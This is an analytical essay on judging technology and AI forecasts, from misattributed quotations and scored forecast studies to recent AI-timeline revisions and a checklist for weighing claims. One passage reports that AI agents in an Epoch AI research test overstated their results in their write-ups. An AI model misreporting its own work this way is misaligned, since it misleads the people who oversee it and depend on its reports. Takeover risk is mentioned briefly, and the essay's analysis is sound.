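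The first row is still consistent with the modest conclusion, since a 5.8% chance is about one in 17, which is far from impossible. It also shows that approval and dismissal can differ in strength as evidence. Dismissal lowers the chance of success from 10% to 5.8%, while its absence raises it to 36%, because these experts dismiss so many projects that their not dismissing one is stronger evidence.

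Lists of failed optimistic predictions have the same problem. Early AI researchers did miss their deadlines, but a list of those failures can't show how often forecasts that a technology will arrive soon come true unless it also includes the successful ones.

Yudkowsky pointed out another selection effect. The first impressive things that machines do tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overrated. His example is chess, since Deep Blue won without general intelligence. A list of feats that machines achieved surprisingly early therefore consists partly of feats that were easier than they looked.

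### Quotations that people made up

Some of the most popular entries are predictions that nobody is known to have made. Many lists quote Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office around 1900, as saying "Everything that can be invented has been invented." Nobody has found the sentence in his speeches or reports. His report for 1899 described a rise in patents, and he later said he expected the new century's inventions to make all earlier ones look insignificant.

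The line does appear in a joke in the British humour magazine *Punch* from about the same time. An older source may be Henry Ellsworth, an earlier head of the office, who wrote in 1843 that the pace of invention seemed "to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". He was marvelling at how much people were inventing, and in the same report he planned for more patents.

In the other favourite, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers". No record of this from his lifetime has turned up. The most likely origin is a remark by his son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told IBM's shareholders in 1953 that the company had gone on a sales trip expecting orders for five of its new 701 computers and had come back with 18. A sales forecast for one expensive model seems to have become a forecast for the whole world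 market.

Real remarks also change as people repeat them. An editor's note in the reprint of Clarke's second chapter presents "Worthless" as George Airy's one-word reply when the British government asked him about Babbage's calculating engine in 1842. Airy did call the machine worthless in his autobiography, but he wrote that he had answered "entering fully into the matter", so the one-word version makes a considered opinion look like an offhand dismissal.

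One example from the early history of AI is Minsky's "three to eight years", which Muehlhauser traced to a magazine article full of errors. Invented and improved quotations are usually more extreme than what people said, because there is less reason to repeat a cautious remark. A list that has circulated for decades will therefore exaggerate how foolish the experts were, as well as leave out the times they were right.

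### What happens when someone scores the whole set

A fairer method is to choose a group of forecasts before knowing how they turned out, and then score all of them. Researchers have done this for several collections, though they used quite different rules.

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to long-range forecasting, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. According to Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, the book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute. It listed 100 technical innovations as "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight reviewers judge the list, and they rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

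Kahn and Wiener attached no probabilities to their predictions. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Muehlhauser reads their wording as 90–95% confidence and calls them grossly overconfident. If they meant 90% and 45 of the 100 predictions came true, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

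Kott and Perconti (2018) got a much better result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The two US Army Research Laboratory researchers gathered 81 forecasts for about 2020, published between 1991 and 2000. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a war novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists each scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). The average score was 0.76.

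Kott and Perconti also describe a 2013 study by Fye, Mullins and colleagues, in which 38–39% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. The third group of results below comes from Arb Research, a consultancy that Karnofsky hired in 2022 to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein.

| Forecasts | Number scored | What counted as right | Result |
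|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list | 100 | A panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye, Mullins and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | Not given | It happened close to the forecast year | 38–39% |
| Fye, Mullins and colleagues, 11 or more years ahead | Not given | The same | 14% |
| Military technology for 2020 | 81 | A working system existed by 2020, with part marks | 76% |
| Asimov | 52 | Scorers judged it correct, leaving out unclear cases | 44% |
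| Clarke | 277 | The same | 47% |
| Heinlein | 60 | The same | 32% |

The gap between 14% and 76% is largely due to different scoring rules. Fye, Mullins and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. If someone said in 2000 that a device would arrive in 2020, it had to appear between 2014 and 2026. They would have counted a device that appeared in 2010 as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a success because it existed by the target year. Kott and Perconti also didn't require widespread use, so a weapon could earn full marks if any country had tested a prototype, even if no army had bought it.

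In two of the studies, some fields were easier to forecast than others. On Kahn and Wiener's list, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Among the military forecasts, those about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright explains that computing was already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Forecasts based on chess trend lines succeeded for the same reason.

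Karnofsky commissioned Arb's study to answer a challenge from Tyler Cowen, who had asked how good past thinkers were at prediction and warned against picking those famous for having been right. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were famous for their fiction, so Arb used only their non-fiction. It searched 475 files, covering about a third of what they had published. The figures in the table are for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

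Asimov was right on some specific points. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a manned expedition. But he also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1964 that people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on Earth, even without knowing where those friends were. But Clarke, who had accused others of failures of nerve, also predicted that fusion-powered factories might be extracting metals from the sea by 2000 and that robots would be "dotted all over Mars" by 1983.

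Karnofsky concluded that the three had done about as well as a thoughtful person might at something they hadn't worked on very hard, with Asimov the most impressive and Heinlein the least. That seems reasonable, but he had no group of ordinary people to compare them with. How good a 45% hit rate is depends on how likely the predicted events seemed at the time.

Most of the errors in these studies came from expecting too much, because most of the forecasts said that something *would* exist. Such a forecast can fail only if the thing appears late or never. The scorers therefore mostly missed people who expected too little, while collections of famous mistakes mostly leave out people who expected too much. Kott and Perconti say they did not count technologies that appeared without anyone having predicted them, though they consider such failures just as serious.

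In a small 1981 study, researchers obtained predictions for 18 developments in mental health care, nine that would happen within 30 years and nine that wouldn't. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Testing Clarke's law about elderly scientists would take a much larger study, such as one that collected every claim in a scientific journal over ten years that something could not be done, and marked the sensible claims along with the foolish ones.

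Old predictions are also harder to score than the percentages make it seem. Kott and Perconti removed statements too vague to judge and changed "possible if research succeeds" to "will be available". Their scientists scored the predictions about two years before 2020 and sometimes had to guess what a brief description had meant. Most predictions in Arb's collection had no clear date, so Arb assigned each of these the average waiting time from the same writer's dated predictions.

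Arb's results also depend on how near misses are counted. It put 14 of Asimov's predictions, 48 of Clarke's and 7 of Heinlein's in a category for ambiguous cases and near misses, which Karnofsky left out. Counting them all as wrong would lower the hit rates to 35%, 40% and 28%. Some successes were also hard to avoid. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it, so he was bound to be right once.

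Graders don't always agree on how to score a prediction. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an OpenAI model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Of the ten that matched predictions in Arb's set, seven received the same score. Clarke predicted in 1964 that people would be able to contact each other anywhere. Arb lowered the prediction's difficulty rating to "speculative but on trend", but Karnofsky thought it was one of Clarke's most impressive. Graders who are used to mobile phones may find it hard to judge how strange the idea sounded at the time.

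## How far should claims made now be discounted?

Some people in today's debate about machine intelligence publicly grade their own old predictions, which makes them easier to judge than Simon or Hut. They disagree about what to conclude from the record. Rodney Brooks and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus distrust claims that human-level machines are near, while the AI Futures Project distrusts claims that they are far off. Others accept that AI is improving quickly but expect it to change the world slowly, and some policy researchers would prepare without settling on a date.

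### Discounting claims that it is near

The argument for distrusting short forecasts is that researchers have made them in one boom after another, each time believing they had found the key to intelligence. Brooks made this argument as early as March 1988, in a magazine column he reprinted in *AI: great expectations* (2025). Expert systems had disappointed their buyers, and new companies were forming around neural networks. He expected high hopes and modest results again, because he thought intelligence was a large collection of simpler processes that people would have to work out one at a time.

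Two of Brooks's examples have aged badly. He made fun of Edmund Berkeley, who in 1949 imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, and of a Stanford professor who supposedly said in 1962 that people would soon instruct computers in English through neural networks. In 2025 Brooks acknowledged that machines now take dictation, translate and write programs on request, and that he had overstated what the professor said. He still thinks both forecasts were unwarranted at the time. The professor's planned machine had 1,500 adjustable weights, and today's language models needed more than a billion times as many. Brooks is right about the timing, but anyone the column persuaded to ignore neural networks would have missed the method that eventually worked.

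On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. In August he settled seven more ahead of their dates, which left 19 open (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026).

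His robot predictions look strongest. He predicted that a robot able to help old people get out of bed, wash and use the toilet would arrive no earlier than 2028. By August 2026, he knew of no robot that could do even one of these things repeatedly. But a robot arriving in 2060 would also satisfy a "no earlier than" forecast, so the high score mainly shows that these products were slow to arrive.

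The list is a weaker guide to machines that do mental work. Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that its key paper had already appeared. Language models fit both predictions, but he says he had no idea what the thing would be and was lucky with the date. He also expected that by 2020 the popular press would be announcing the end of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), but every leading AI system in 2026 still uses it. His remaining dates include an AI with a continuous existence "at the level of a mouse" no earlier than 2030 and a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog no earlier than 2048, but neither helps much in estimating when a machine could do an accountant's job.

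Brooks had also predicted that no driverless taxi would take passengers wherever they liked within part of a major American city before 2032. Waymo already appears to offer this. Brooks puts Waymo in a category he added in January 2025, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like the promised achievement but depend on people behind the scenes. He is right that Waymo's cars sometimes need human help. When the power failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for human confirmation that some of them blocked junctions while they waited. But no one sits at the wheel, and Brooks added the category after seeing the result, so it would be fairer to count this prediction as a miss.

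Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the economy all move at different speeds, and that people make mistakes by assuming they move at the same speed. This is probably the best lesson from his list, though deployment can surprise him too. He foresaw nothing like the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later.

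Marcus applies the same history to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, written that May, he recalled promises that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017 and that language models would stop making things up within months of 2023. He also objected that the scenario needs many unlikely things to happen on time. If there are eight, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of all eight happening is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

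That number is tiny almost entirely because the calculation assumes the steps are independent. Most steps in the scenario depend on how fast AI improves, so if one happens, the next becomes more likely. If a single cause decided all eight, the chance would be 5%. The same multiplication would make any detailed forecast look very unlikely, including one of slow AI progress.

Marcus did better with a dated claim. He thought there was only a small chance that AI agents would be reliably advancing AI research by the end of 2025, and the AI Futures Project agrees in its own review that they were helping less by then than the scenario had said. A passage he wrote in the summer of 2025, and published the following March in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, has aged less well. He saw no evidence then that AI could outcompete human scientists and technologists at anything but menial work,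 such as autocomplete for coding. By August 2026 AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions. In the same passage he said it "beggars belief" that all the weaknesses he listed, from invented facts to poor planning, would be gone in 24 to 36 months. That period ends in the summer of 2028, and he may well be right, because only one of those weaknesses has to remain.

The usual reply to Brooks and Marcus is that the founders of AI had a handful of small programs and no measured trend to extend, while forecasters now have several. Ajeya Cotra used such a trend in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She made five guesses at the computing needed to train a human-level machine, some of them from comparisons with the brain, and worked out when companies could afford it, arriving at a forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds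 that her assumptions mostly came true, including that more computing would keep producing better AI, but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. The 2050s haven't come yet, and Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, is a co-author of *AI 2027*. But Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040 by 2022. If her careful forecast from a measured trend was wrong, it seems to have been too late, not too early like Simon's.

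Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of near-term AI progress with 18 months of results. Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. When they promised something within six months, a reader would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months, roughly one to three times the promised wait. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. This discount also may not apply to predictions of human-level machine intelligence, where one unsolved problem could add decades.

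### Discounting claims that it is far

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, which fits the scored forecasts of Olympiad medals and benchmark scores. So there is a fair case for moving long forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project has tried to say how much earlier, and its dates have moved a good deal. They concern three milestones:

- An automated coder is AI so good that an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
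- A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose, on its own, over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what most people mean by AGI.

When the scenario came out in April 2025, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028. The group replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, partly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The table shows the median dates Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have given since then.

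| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, something the scenario put a year away takes about 18 months. They had expected a score of 85% on a test of fixing software faults by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%, but OpenAI's revenue slightly beat their forecast. Few forecasters publish a grade like this, and it gives a discount well within Todd's range.

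The earlier dates in April came partly from measurements and partly from judgement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that time horizons had been growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though nobody knows the right figure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by August their dates had barely changed and they felt somewhat more confident.

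Twelve weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts. They wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence was a report by METR, whose staff had looked at data inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase.

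From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That figure is uncertain, since METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If 80% of the increase comes from AI, AI alone would account for a speed-up of between 1.24 (1 + 0.8 × 0.3) and 2.6 (1 + 0.8 × 2). The 80% is also a guess, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

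The result was also unlikely under the group's own model. In August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Suppose a reader trusts that 4%, and thinks METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. In 1,000 such cases METR would report a speed-up 120 times and be right in only 24 of them, so the reader should still think the speed-up is probably not real. A reader who trusts the model less will believe METR more, but then has less reason to believe the model's next forecast. The group kept only the runs of the model that matched METR's estimate, and these gave a median of February 2027. They say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

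Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of them rely on what one company has reported about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Others gave early dates that autumn too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026). By AGI he means a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In March 2025 he had said five to ten years. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg, his co-founder, gave "Minimal AGI" more than a 50% chance before 2028 and provisionally put it at 65%. Legg's estimate has hardly changed since 2011, when he told Alexander Kruel that human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

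Paul Christiano, who had given Olympiad gold a chance of under 8%, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years (Forbes Australia, *"Sock puppets"*, 2026). His warning deserves more weight than the same words from a habitual optimist because he has a record of caution. But he was describing what AI might do, and he didn't give a date for a machine that can do every task.

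The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and complains that many people who changed their minds in November were catching up with things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. That may be so, but it is an odd defence of the new dates. Forecasters should revise when they learn something, but Lifland's date moved about three years in three months, just after he had grown more confident. The model's dates had moved three to five years the other way the previous winter. The evidence seems to rule out confidence in a distant date, but it is not nearly good enough to choose between 2027 and 2032.

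### Fast progress, slow effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly whatever the machines can do. The political writer Richard Hanania thinks people who said AI would get much better very fast have been right, but he asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

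There is good evidence for a gap between what AI produces and what reaches users. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). People still have to decide what to build, check it and find users for it.

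People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced programmers using early-2025 tools took 19% longer but believed they had been 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the result doesn't show how fast programmers work now. But it is a reason to be careful with any forecast that extrapolates from self-reported speed-ups, as one of the AI Futures Project's November methods does.

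Ramez Naam applies the argument to work inside the AI companies, where slow customers and regulators can't explain why progress falls short of forecasts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he extends his comparison of task lengths to real research tasks and finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than a hundred times too high at an 80% success rate. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete at that rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario or METR's trend implied.

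Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This can be consistent with slower growth at higher success rates if agents are quickly learning to do long tasks sometimes but only slowly learning to do them reliably. Even so, OpenAI's researchers value their coding agents highly. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep them for three months.

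Two tests in 2026 checked whether AI could do the more inventive part of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test from October. AI agents had to find a way of training a language model that improved it as much as a method people had recently invented, in which the model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing that method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but they already knew of the method, so theirs was a different and easier test.

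In the other test, reported in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected both attempts. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent.

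These results count against the claim that AI could already replace researchers, but less against the claim that it could by 2027. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most human researchers given the same budget would probably not have matched it either. The other test used only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the answers. And 15% is higher than the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, and a model reached 97.6% on that tier fourteen months later. Research may take longer to automate, because nobody can grade a new idea as quickly as the answer to a math problem.

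Naam also argues that change will be slower because AI's ability to improve AI is too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. In the simplest model, that means each improvement leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. The total is then 1.11 to 1.25 times the original improvement (1 ÷ 0.9 to 1 ÷ 0.8), which is a useful gain but not an explosion. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. If METR is right about Anthropic, the loop may already be stronger than he thinks. Outsiders can't easily tell because, he complains, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report.

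AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even enthusiastic forecasters expected, which is one clear setback for doubts about economic effects. AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's coding tool was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Revenue measures what customers pay rather than what they get done, but a product that sells this fast is hard to describe as slow to spread. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable machines might help to remove the obstacles to their own use, which would make electricity's slow spread a poor precedent.

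### Preparing for either date

Sarma and colleagues focus on how to prepare for a range of dates rather than on which date is right. Military planners plan for an attack without first agreeing on its probability, and preparing too late for machine intelligence could do far more harm than preparing too early. They suggest deciding in advance which developments would trigger a rethink, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI that automates more than half of AI research.

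Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $25 million of harm if human-level machines arrive within five years. It is worth taking if the chance of their arriving by then is above 1 ÷ 25, or 4%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both take it, so they don't need to agree on the date first.

People can't stop disputing dates if the precaution is expensive. If it costs 15 units and prevents the same 25 units of harm, it is worth taking only when the probability of needing it is above 60%. Paying for independent tests of new models is probably a cheap precaution. The long pause in AI development that Lifland and colleagues want could be an expensive one, since it would delay useful medicines and software as well as dangers. They would answer that it also prevents far more harm, which lowers the threshold. The argument from unequal costs therefore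 settles the easy cases, but people must still dispute both dates and harms in the hard ones. Sarma and colleagues list avoiding the costs of overpreparation among the policies that follow from a long forecast, and they concede that many of their proposals would come too late if the shortest forecasts are right.

Warnings can also do harm. Marcus argues that people who said AGI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity, encouraged governments to use unreliable systems in war, and may leave the public unwilling to listen when AGI does arrive. It is hard to say how much of this the warnings caused, because the companies also had paying customers and publicity of their own. But the worry that the public will stop listening is reasonable, and the history of AI winters supports it. Marcus himself wants much more work on safety and says that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot", so on this point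 he is closer to the people he criticises than either side usually admits.

Mowshowitz asks that a plan work whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027. A researcher who abandons a five-year project because of the November forecasts fails this standard, and so does a government that puts off all its safety rules until 2030.

### Questions to put to any claim

- What event does it predict? Hassabis's AGI has to match the full range of human thought, while Legg's "Minimal AGI" is an easier target and Christiano was talking about a loss of control. A headline could report all three as "AGI by 2029".
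- By when, and how surely? "No earlier than 2032" and "by 2032" are nearly opposite claims. A 35% chance before 2028 means that the forecaster thinks it probably won't happen by then.
- On what grounds? An extended trend is better than a feeling, but someone still has to choose where the line should stop, as Kokotajlo did when he changed three years to one. It also matters whether outsiders can see the data.
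- What would refute it? If 2027 ends with AI companies still depending on human researchers, the AI Futures Project's forecast has failed, unless there has been a "substantial deliberate slowdown". The authors should say beforehand how much of a slowdown would count. Brooks would have had less trouble with Waymo if he had said in 2018 whether remote helpers were allowed.
- How did the speaker's earlier dated claims do? This means all of them, including the ones nobody repeats. It helps to know whether the speaker kept a list before the results came in, and who did the marking.
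- What does the speaker gain from being believed? Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI. Brooks's company sells warehouse robots that compete with the humanoid ones he doubts, and Marcus helped to found it. The AI Futures Project is campaigning for a slowdown. But Todd found that company leaders, with the most money at stake, had been only a little too optimistic, so an interest is a reason to check the grounds of a claim rather than to assume the opposite.
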